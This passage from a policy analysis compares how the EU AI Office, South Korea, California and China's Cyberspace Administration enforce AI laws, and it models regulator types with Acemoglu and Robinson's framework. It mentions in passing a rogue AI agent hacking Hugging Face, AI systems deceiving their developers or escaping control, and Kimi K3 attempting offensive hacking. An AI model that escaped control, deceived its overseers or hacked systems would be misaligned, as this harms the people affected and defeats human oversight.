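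Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The requests for information support his claim that the Act is more than rules on paper, but a threat of recall is weak evidence for it until the Office has evaluated a model.

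The AI Office's first four months without a fine are not in themselves a bad sign. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect, but fined nobody in the first year. A new regulator should be making formal demands by its second year, and the AI Office began making them within three weeks.

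### Staff, money and access

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to Soares. Thirty-four worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Others worked on tasks such as promoting the use of AI in Europe, so fewer than 145 people enforced the Act. The compliance team had roughly one person for each company that received a request in August.

The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two teams together have 72 people, or 45 per cent of that target. The new posts would bring the total to 110, or 69 per cent, if they all went to supervising these models. They probably won't, since the Office has also taken on supervising many AI systems.

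Suppose 13 of the 38 safety staff ran evaluations and each evaluation took 30 person-weeks, as in the invented example earlier. They could finish 19 a year, enough to cover just under half of the 40 releases in that example. The Office doesn't have to evaluate every model, but it could easily fall behind if several developers launched at once.

Outside experts could add to this. A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists supports the Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help evaluating dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. At the $250,000 a year per specialist assumed earlier, that would buy around 40 years of one person's work if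 none of it went to compute.

Senior hiring has been slow. The Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, in July 2026, in time for the start of enforcement.

Before August, the EU depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier promised that once the Commission's powers began, it would obtain access to Mythos if needed, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. The Commission has not announced any use of its formal power to obtain access.

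The Office therefore fits different types depending on the function. When it demands information, it is a Shackled Leviathan, because it has the staff to send requests and follow them up, and courts can check it. When it evaluates frontier models, it provisionally fits the loose paper type, because it has sweeping powers, a small team and no completed evaluation. One thorough evaluation of a leading model, followed by a change the developer had resisted, would be enough reason to reconsider that label.

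### National authorities

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the Act on its territory and a single contact point for them. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that cites a European Parliament briefing. So at most eight met the deadline, and 19 were at least seven months late.

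Notification is only a small part of capacity, since a state may have a busy regulator and forget the paperwork, or name an office that has no engineers. Spain created a specialised AI agency before the Act took effect, while Germany chose its existing network regulator. The Act requires states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff. Those reports would be the best place to look for the number of technical specialists, which matters more than total headcount because most of an authority's staff may regulate telephones or electricity.

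Since August 2026, national authorities have had to enforce bans on practices such as manipulative AI, and rules on labelling AI-generated content, for systems that the AI Office doesn't supervise. In a state that hasn't named an authority, no public body has the mandate to apply the law yet, so the state lacks even a Paper Leviathan. A state that has named an authority but given it no specialists fits the loose paper type. A company could notice the difference when choosing where in the EU to set up its headquarters.

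Similar weaknesses slowed the enforcement of European data protection law. Christoph notes that some of the 27 national data protection authorities were criticised as underfunded and inconsistent. Central enforcement avoids these problems for general-purpose models, but not for systems such as a small company's recruitment program.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed and moved

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act, postponed the rules on "high-risk" systems. These systems include programs that select job applicants, assess borrowers or decide who gets into a school, and AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the amendment took effect on 27 July.

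| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2026 in the amendment's account | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some exceptions, such as AI for police and banks. For the systems it supervises, the Office can now enter and seal business premises in the EU, order companies to keep data, and impose daily penalties until they comply. It can also make companies that break the rules pay the cost of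 supervising them. If a national authority asks it to look into one of these systems, the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

Again, the powers took effect before all the procedures were in place. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission published draft rules for these cases on 12 October and planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

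The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules: the national authorities were late, and so were the technical standards that tell companies how to comply in practice. Without the standards, a hospital supplier might have spent heavily on compliance only to learn a year later that it had measured the wrong thing. This supports the view that the legislature was correcting a mistake. So does the fact that it changed the law openly, set fixed new dates, left the powers over general-purpose models alone and added a ban. A government that wanted a paper regulator is also unlikely to have given the AI Office the right to search buildings.

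The member states' failure to set up their authorities on time is harder to excuse, because their ministers then voted in the Council for a delay that they justified partly by that failure. If this happened again, it would begin to look like Acemoglu and Robinson's reluctance from the top, in which those responsible for building an institution benefit from its weakness.

The amendment is also vague about resources. The AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget procedure, so the law doesn't guarantee any specific sum or any staff posts.

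The 16-month delay gives companies more time to launch products that may remain exempt from the high-risk rules after the delay ends. The rules apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a company launches a hiring program in October 2027, it can go on selling the same version for years without meeting the rules. Under the original date, it would have had to comply before the launch. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

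On balance, the postponement is better evidence of a legislature correcting itself than of a paper regulator. Preparation has continued since then. According to Uuk, the Commission published a draft template in November for companies and public bodies that must assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights, and invited comments until January 2027. A second delay in late 2027, with standards or authorities still missing, would reverse this judgement.

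### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it and can demand documents, inspect companies and order them to stop or correct violations. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI or with "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in healthcare, hiring and lending. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

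The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the ministry. This applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations that also meet other conditions. Officials acknowledged in January 2026 that no model in the world then qualified, so the ministry initially had no frontier models to supervise under this requirement. Newer models may qualify.

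The ministry can impose fines of up to 30 million won for only three offences: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative and disobeying an order. A developer that skips its risk assessment therefore cannot be fined unless the ministry notices and orders it to comply, and the developer then disobeys.

The government also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would impose no fines and normally open no investigations, except in serious cases such as deaths. It set up a help desk for companies instead. Because the government chose not to impose fines, their absence in 2026 is little evidence of whether the ministry can collect them.

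South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications, and planned to grow to about 30 researchers. It tests models and studies risks but cannot compel anyone. The Act provides for it to do safety work for the ministry, so its researchers count towards the ministry's capacity. Britain's AISI, by contrast, has no regulator to serve. Thirty people could study a few models in depth, but not everything a frontier developer releases.

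Constraints on the ministry are stronger, because companies can challenge its decisions in court. If a company objects to a fine within 60 days, the case goes to a court, and the company can also sue over an order to correct a violation. A better reason for concern is that the ministry also promotes the AI industry, which the government wants to make one of the world's top three. To enforce the law strictly, the ministry would have to embarrass the companies it promotes.

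For frontier models, the ministry provisionally fits the loose paper type, although the Act is stronger than Japan's law, which has no penalties. The ministry can be judged more fairly after the grace period ends. It should then investigate at least one large foreign company and check that the company obeys the resulting order.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

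Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office summaries, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This partly fills a gap in federal and British oversight.

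California's law defines an incident narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it as a loss of control only if someone dies or is physically injured, which is how the Hugging Face hack could fall below the threshold. A separate category covers models that deceive their own developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under such a law, officials may learn a lot about the aftermath of a disaster but little about near misses.

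The emergency office mainly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It can receive a report from an AI developer, but it has no power under SB 53 to demand the model and test it. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The attorney general has plenty of lawyers but would need engineers, or a whistleblower, to discover that a plausible safety report was false. SB 53 does protect employees who report serious dangers.

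In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required, which OpenAI denied. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. The dispute shows how the law can work without a large inspectorate, because outsiders could compare what a company had published with what it did. They can't do this with the confidential reports to the emergency office, which will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

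The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states have continued to pass them, including 2026 laws on private auditors in Illinois and California. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Their win probably makes a broad federal ban on state laws less likely.

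California's type again depends on the function. The state has a mandate covering published frameworks and incident reports, and a court must approve any penalty. Its capacity is unproven, so it lies between the shackled and loose paper types for this function. SB 53 creates neither a mandate to stop a dangerous release nor a testing body, and the state has no oversight in that area.

### The fines compared with turnover

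Christoph estimates that 3 per cent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, which implies a turnover of at least €300 billion. A turnover of €300 billion a year is about €822 million a day, or €9,500 a second. The table uses assumed exchange rates of 1,700 won and $1.15 to the euro.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
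| EU AI Act, for models | €9 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| SB 53, per violation | €870,000 | 0.0003% | 91 seconds |
| AI Basic Act | €18,000 | 0.000006% | 2 seconds |

California would have to penalise more than 10,000 separate violations to match the maximum European fine, and South Korea would have to impose about half a million fines. A 1 per cent chance of the full European fine is an expected loss of €90 million, roughly a hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

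The European maximum is also heavy for small developers, because the alternative limit of €15 million is more than 3 per cent of turnover for any company with sales below €500 million. A start-up with sales of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 per cent of that amount, although any fine must be proportionate.

A withdrawal could cost more than a fine. A company that made a fifth of its sales in the EU, all from one model, would lose 3.3 per cent of its annual turnover if that model were withdrawn there for two months. Korean fines and Californian penalties are far smaller, but they may still matter to a company that wants to avoid a public finding that it broke a safety law.

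### Critics who want more enforcement and critics who fear discretion

Complaints that the AI Office is too passive were loudest just before its powers began. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, said Europe had met the Hugging Face hack with "silence". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Commission officials disputed this, saying OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Even by the officials' account, the EU learned of the incidents from the companies.

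The formal requests in August answered part of the criticism. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have since made a more specific complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims such as how much compute a developer used or how a model performed in tests. The AI Office's small staff and the lack of any announced evaluation support their argument. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another research organisation, wanted the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. A request to more than 30 companies leaves a small team less time for each, but it also gives the Office a basis for comparing them.

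South Korean civil society groups complained that the AI Basic Act gives more protection to companies that use AI than to the people the AI affects. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system may count as the "user" entitled to a notice, while the patient or borrower has fewer rights. The small fines and long grace period also suggest that the law is weak.

Korean start-ups worry that they can't tell which systems count as high-impact. In a late-2025 survey by the Startup Alliance, an industry group, only about 2 per cent of AI start-ups said they had a proper plan for complying. Lack of effort may explain some of this, but vague categories give officials more freedom to choose whom to pursue. In California, opponents complain less about the attorney general's discretion than about the prospect of 50 different state laws. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting developers meet its incident-reporting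 duty through an equivalent federal rule, if the state accepts one.

The strongest argument that a regulator has too much discretion concerns the European Commission, which investigates a developer, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine. Under the July rules, almost any step in an investigation restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years. The Commission can also block a model urgently on "other grounds relating to the public interest" that the Act covers. This phrase is broad, and a company whose model is blocked could lose its European customers overnight.

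The Commission still has less freedom than the US Commerce Department had when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It needs at least initial evidence that the developer broke a published law, and its decision can be challenged in court. Before the first emergency, it could limit its discretion further by publishing what evidence it would require for an urgent ban and how soon it would review such a ban.

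## China's AI regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides which generative AI services companies may offer to the Chinese public, and it can take a service offline if the company skips a required step. It is a Despotic Leviathan in controlling online content, where it has broad legal powers, ample resources and almost no outside check. For severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, it provisionally fits the strict paper type, because it has not shown that it can test for these risks and is no more accountable than it is on content.

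### The CAC and the bodies around it

The CAC grew out of the Communist Party's propaganda system. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to an internet office that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up in 2011. It issues rules and fines under its state name, and also has a Party name as the office of a secretive commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Since 2018 it has formally come under the Party's Central Committee instead of the State Council. In 2022 its director was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

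Other authorities share the work. Six of them joined the CAC in issuing the Interim Measures for generative AI services, the main set of rules, in 2023. They were the planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries for education, science, industry and public security. The police also pursue individuals who misuse AI. In August 2026 they publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several involving AI. Most of the culprits received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

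The standards committee TC260 writes the tests companies have to pass. Its 2025 standard for generative AI is officially a recommendation, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the de facto benchmark for registering large models.

### What a company must do before a launch

The heaviest duties in the Interim Measures apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which could describe almost any popular chatbot. Under TC260's 2024 requirements, the forerunner of the current standard, a company launching such a service must first reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. People must then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.

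Next the company tests the model's answers. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to 1,000 of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer, which covers subjects such as Chinese history and politics. Without the 5 per cent limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive.

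The company may carry out this security assessment itself or pay an outside laboratory to do it. It then has to file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). The company must complete the filing before the public can use the service, so it works much like a licence rather than a mere notification. An app that only calls someone else's filed model needs a lighter registration with the provincial office.

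After the launch, the company must label the text, images, audio and video that the service generates. Since September 2025, it has had to include both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The app must also display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

Chinese regulators built this system one technology at a time. It began with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and by 2026 also covered services that imitate human companions, according to the law firm guide *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

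### Registered services and penalties

The number of filed services has grown almost twentyfold in under three years. The figures below come from Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of filed services.

| Date | Filed services | Registered apps |
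|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | None reported |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC enforces the rules largely through campaigns, in which provincial offices and online platforms concentrate on one problem for several months. The first phase of the 2026 campaign, which began in April, targeted unfiled models, weak filters, missing labels and "data poisoning" (planting false material for models to learn from). The second phase dealt with false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

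| Campaign | AI products, sites or apps | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase | 14,000 | 6 million | 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase, to early September | 2,400 | 5.6 million | 49,000 |

In November the CAC said platforms had removed another 47,000 items and acted against 3,961 accounts for using AI to impersonate public figures, Xinhua reported. These totals measure effort more than difficulty, since platforms can delete millions of posts automatically.

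The CAC has been willing to confront a powerful company, at least over labels. In April 2026 it summoned the operators of three products made by ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, for failing to label AI-generated content properly (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*).

HexCode (2026), *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, describes two smaller companies. A firm in Sichuan ran a small chatbot and image generator inside the WeChat app without either kind of label or a security assessment, and the regulator ordered it offline. A firm in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to other companies' models. It had also skipped the assessment, and received a warning and an order to correct this. Operators can also go to prison. In January 2026 a court heard the appeal in China's first case of an AI provider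 sentenced over pornographic content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### Staff, provincial offices and laboratories

The CAC does not publish its structure, staffing or budget, as DigiChina points out, so outsiders cannot count its engineers. But the number of filings it completes gives a rough idea of how thorough its reviews can be. It completed 133 in September and October 2026, a rate of about 800 a year. If each had required the 30 person-weeks assumed earlier for a full test of a frontier model, the CAC would have needed about 540 evaluators. Many of the services are small and need less testing, but at this pace the CAC must rely heavily on tests that companies run or pay for.

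It also relies on its provincial offices. Guangdong had 266 filed services by late November, according to Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). That was about a fifth of the national total a few weeks earlier. An office in a province with few AI companies gets much less practice with filings.

The offices also use different methods. Xinhua reported that in the first phase of the 2026 campaign, Zhejiang's office had companies check their training data and retest their models frequently, while Jiangsu's opened a channel for public complaints. Some cities in these provinces want to attract the companies that the offices inspect. In July 2026, Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, was drafting regulations to promote its AI industry.

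Companies do much of the enforcement. Huawei's app store now checks whether a generative AI app has filed and labels its content, so an unfiled app may never reach users. A regulator that can enlist the country's app stores and largest platforms needs fewer staff of its own. China's regulators clearly have the capacity to enforce content controls.

### What the tests cover

The 31 risks in the 2024 requirements fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. These risks concern the answers a service gives, and the regulator can learn little from them about what the underlying model could do for a determined attacker.

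The pass mark supports the same conclusion. A service can pass even if it answers 100 of 1,000 questions unacceptably. A government might tolerate that rate for insults or clumsy remarks about history, which it can delete later, but not for working instructions for making a pathogen.

Chinese policy does address more serious dangers. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen risk monitoring and assessment for AI, and that a mandatory safety standard for AI agents is on the way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists emergency response guidelines for generative AI services. A national AI safety framework, revised in 2025, names loss of control and help with weapons among the risks. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports a third version that extends to agents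 and models with public weights. These documents show that officials know about the dangers, but not that they test AI systems for them.

During the 2026 campaign, the developer MiniMax reported blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software with its models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for biological, chemical and hacking risks. China therefore has people who could do such work for the CAC. Under the rule used for Norvia's Signals Office, however, they count towards the CAC's capacity only if it can order a test and receive the results. The CAC has not published any such test.

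American and British testing centres found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, which gives some reason to doubt the filing process. The finding doesn't prove that the process missed the danger, because a chatbot on sale in China may have filters that a downloaded copy of the model lacks, though anyone can download a copy.

### Courts, the legislature and the press

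The best-documented example of the CAC's discretion concerns data, not AI. On 2 July 2021, the CAC began a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, which had raised $4.4 billion in a New York share sale two days earlier. The existing rules did not clearly allow a review of a foreign share sale. On 10 July, the CAC published a draft rule that would require such reviews for companies like DiDi. The rules gave a maximum of three and a half months for contested cases, but the review took over a year. It ended with a $1.2 billion fine, and the CAC withheld the full decision on grounds of national security.

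Agencies usually can't write their own mandates, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) came close to doing so here. The fine also shows that it can penalize large firms as well as small ones.

It isn't clear that anyone can sue the CAC. Its rules on content enforcement provide a right to appeal and to go to court, but DigiChina could not find any lawsuits against the central office. In 2019, a Harbin court ruled that the city's equivalent office was not an administrative body that could be sued. A year later, Shanghai's office appeared as a defendant, apparently without disputing that it could be sued, and the court dismissed the case for other reasons. The CAC issued new enforcement procedures in 2023, so the position may have improved, but no court is known to have reversed one of its decisions on AI.

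Chinese courts restrain other parts of the state. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Rise of the Chinese Judiciary and Its Limits*, studied more than 1.6 million judicial documents and found that courts accepted 79 per cent more cases against the government from 2014 to 2020. They conclude that the judiciary has become a more significant check on government power. Courts are most effective against local governments and much less effective in political matters that involve the Party. A provincial office that fined a company over a missing label might lose in court, but a challenge to the central CAC over political content would have little chance of success.

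The legislature has mostly added to the CAC's powers, through a cybersecurity law in 2016 and laws on data and personal information in 2021. A general AI law has been on the State Council's agenda since 2023, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that it had not passed. In July 2026 the planning commission talked of speeding up the law. Without such a law, the regulators write most of the AI rules.

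Journalists are badly placed to criticise the CAC because it licenses online news services. Public concern can still lead regulators to act on a problem. Between 2017 and 2020, videos that swapped people's faces caught the public's attention, and regulators responded with stopgap measures and later with rules on deepfakes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Citizens can also report AI companies to the CAC, but neither public concern nor these reports let them contest the CAC's own decisions.

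### How the 2023 rules changed

The fate of the CAC's first draft of the Interim Measures is the best evidence against a simple despotic label. The CAC published the draft in April 2023, 132 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covered research as well as public services and required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. Experts called it unworkable. Brussee (2026) reports in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* that ten of them discussed the draft in an online forum, and none suggested that the authorities might overhaul it.

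The authorities overhauled the draft 64 days after the comment period closed. The final version exempted research and any service not offered to the public, and asked companies only to take effective steps to improve their data. The CAC gave up the control it had claimed three months earlier over a large part of AI development.

Brussee then checked whether this was typical by comparing the drafts and final versions of 25 CAC documents from 2014 to 2023. One measure was Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.78 for subjects on which the CAC probably had strong views, such as censorship. It was 0.53 for subjects such as consumer protection, which means those drafts changed much more.

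Documents also changed more when more agencies were involved. This surprised Brussee because earlier research had described the CAC as dominating the other ministries. Rules on socially contentious subjects did not change more than others overall. The sample is small, Brussee judged the CAC's preferences by subject, and a word count doesn't distinguish an important exemption from a minor wording edit. The CAC also doesn't publish the comments it receives, so outsiders can't trace a change to a particular objection.

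There are at least two other explanations for the reversal in 2023. One is that other ministries pressed for it. The CAC issued the draft alone but the final version with six other authorities, some of which exist to promote science and industry. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) describes an earlier rivalry, in which the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security fought for years over control of data protection and few regulations passed as a result. The other explanation is that Party leaders ordered the change. In late April 2023, while the comment period was still open, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for more attention to developing general AI. Comments, ministries and leaders may all have contributed to the reversal, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

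### Whether bargaining inside the state is constraint

Scholars disagree about what such episodes mean. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a common view in Washington that China's AI rules are unimportant because Xi and the Party can ignore them at will. Others think the CAC cares only about security and overrides everyone else. Brussee finds that the CAC has to deal with competing agencies and goals. In this account, consultation helps the state balance security against development without changing its basic priorities.

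None of them asks whether this amounts to constraint in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, but their disagreement is relevant to that question. One could argue that it does, starting from Wang's point that officials often act for groups outside the state. If the industry ministry regularly speaks for AI developers, developers have a way to get a rule changed, and it worked in 2023. An observer who looked only for lawsuits and hostile newspapers would miss this influence.

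The stronger case is that bargaining within the government doesn't count as a shackle. For Acemoglu and Robinson, people outside the elite must hold the shackles. A ministry can defend developers as long as its superiors want growth, but developers can't make it do so, and people harmed by an AI product may have no ministry on their side. Brussee's results fit this reading, because the rules on online content, where the public's dispute is with the state itself, were among those that changed least. The bargaining was also over a general rule, so it doesn't help a company that the CAC has just ordered offline.

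Competition between ministries limits the CAC more than the word "despotic" suggests, and companies can plan around the leadership's desire for a strong AI industry. But this restraint would disappear if the leaders changed their minds, whereas a shackled regulator has to obey the courts even when political leaders don't want it to. The CAC therefore does not count as constrained. That conclusion would need revisiting if a company or a citizen won a case against the central CAC and the CAC complied.

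### Despotic over content, paper over severe risks

Some of the CAC's capacity for content control would carry over to safety. It knows who offers a public model, can require tests before launch, and can remove a service within days. If TC260 added hacking and biological weapons to its standard, every new applicant would soon have to report test results for both.

The CAC would still need people who could judge the quality of those results. A reviewer who can spot a forbidden political reference may not be able to tell whether a model gave a novice useful help with a virus. The content tests also do little about models with public weights, such as Kimi K3, because users can run these models without the filters.

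For severe risks from public services, the CAC has a mandate, unproven capacity and no effective outside constraint, which makes it a Paper Leviathan in the strict sense. The label is provisional because the CAC's unpublished work may be better than its published standards. The 2023 exemption took models that companies use only for research or internally out of the Interim Measures, so there appears to be no oversight of severe risks from them, although the Party could no doubt make a developer cooperate if it chose to.

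The weakness also has different causes from Colombia's. Chinese leaders wanted companies to develop AI quickly, and they gave the CAC tests to run for the dangers that worried them most. Nothing suggests that they want an incompetent safety regulator in order to protect their own power. If the CAC learned to test frontier models well without becoming accountable to anyone new, it would become despotic in this function too.

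## How a regulator changes type

A regulator that nobody can restrain needs outside checks more urgently than it needs engineers, while one that companies can ignore needs engineers first. This is the main implication of a formal model that Acemoglu and Robinson use to explain why some states become despotic, some weak and some "inclusive" (the model's term for the shackled type). The model describes whole states, so applying it to regulators is an extension. None of the three main House bills on frontier AI in 2026 would give a federal regulator both substantial new means and strong outside checks.

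### The contest between state and society

The model has two players, an elite that controls the state and a society made up of everyone else. The elite invests in state capacity, such as a tax service. Society invests in its ability to organise, for instance through assemblies and associations. Both kinds of strength range from 0 to 1 and decline unless the players keep investing. Strength is also harder to build from a low base. For example, a state with no tax collectors must first train, pay and supervise some.

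In each generation, the elite and society fight once over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if its strength is at least society's strength plus a random number that represents luck, so the stronger side usually wins.

Luck also explains why evenly matched sides invest the most. When the two are level, a slight gain in strength often decides the result. When one is far ahead, it will probably win without further effort and the other will probably lose despite it, so neither has much reason to spend. The state's capacity changes according to this equation:

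ds/dt = max{ (c′)⁻¹[ h(s − x) − max(γ − s, 0) ], 0 } − δ

Here s is the state's capacity, x is society's, and ds/dt is the rate at which s changes. h(s − x) is how much a small gain in strength raises the elite's chance of winning. It is largest when s equals x and falls as the gap widens in either direction. γ is the threshold below which building capacity is harder, and γ − s is the extra cost of each unit for a state below it. The ordinary cost of investing is c, the cost of one more unit is c′, and (c′)⁻¹ converts a given benefit into the amount of investment it justifies. The outer "max" keeps investment from falling below zero, and δ is the rate at which capacity wears away. Society's equation is the same with s and x swapped, although its costs and threshold may differ.

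### Two starting points

Acemoglu and Robinson simulate the model with a cost of 3.25 times the square of investment, which makes (c′)⁻¹ a division by 6.5. Both thresholds are 0.35 and δ is 0.1. In their simulation h is 1 when the sides are level and falls along a cosine curve to 0 when the gap is 1. The example below uses these values and sets the prize at 1, as in their main analysis. (A footnote to the simulation gives 0.6, but then even evenly matched sides would shrink.)

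Country A starts with a state at 0.70 and a society at 0.40. The gap is 0.30, so h is 0.79. Each side invests 0.79 ÷ 6.5, or 0.122, and loses 0.1 to wear, so both grow by 0.022 per unit of time. The state reaches the maximum first, and then society catches up.

Country B's state also starts at 0.70, but its society starts at 0.25. The gap of 0.45 lowers h to 0.58, and the state invests 0.089, less than it loses. Society is also 0.10 below its threshold, so it invests 0.074 and shrinks faster than the state. As the gap widens, both sides invest even less, and society reaches zero after about five units of time. The state then has no opponent, so its capacity declines to about 0.40.

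| Country | Start: state, society | After 5 units of time | Long run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.81, 0.51 | 1, 1 | Inclusive |
| B | 0.70, 0.25 | 0.58, 0 | 0.40, 0 | Despotic |
| C (B reversed) | 0.25, 0.70 | 0, 0.58 | 0, 0.40 | Weak |

Countries A and B start with equally capable states, but B's ends up with less than half the capacity of A's. Acemoglu and Robinson look for this pattern in Switzerland, which became inclusive, and Prussia, which became despotic. They estimate that in 1860 Swiss taxes were about 10 per cent of national income, twice the Prussian share. The Swiss figure is a rough guess because their records cover only central government taxes, which were 1.8 per cent of national income. They infer local taxes from the ratio of local to federal taxes a century later.

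The result also depends on how much the players care about the future. If both care enough, every starting point leads to the inclusive outcome. The strict paper type is not among the model's three outcomes, so it can't explain how a regulator becomes that type.

### Who plays society

In AI oversight, the regulator plays the role of the state and builds up engineers, computers and legal experience. The outsiders who can contest its decisions play the role of society, and they build up lawyers, independent laboratories, and legislative staff who can read a technical report.

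These outsiders are separate players with unequal resources, though. A frontier developer can afford more engineers and lawyers than most regulators, let alone most citizens' groups. A small regulator facing such a developer is in the position of country C's state. It expects to lose, so it has little reason to prepare a difficult case.

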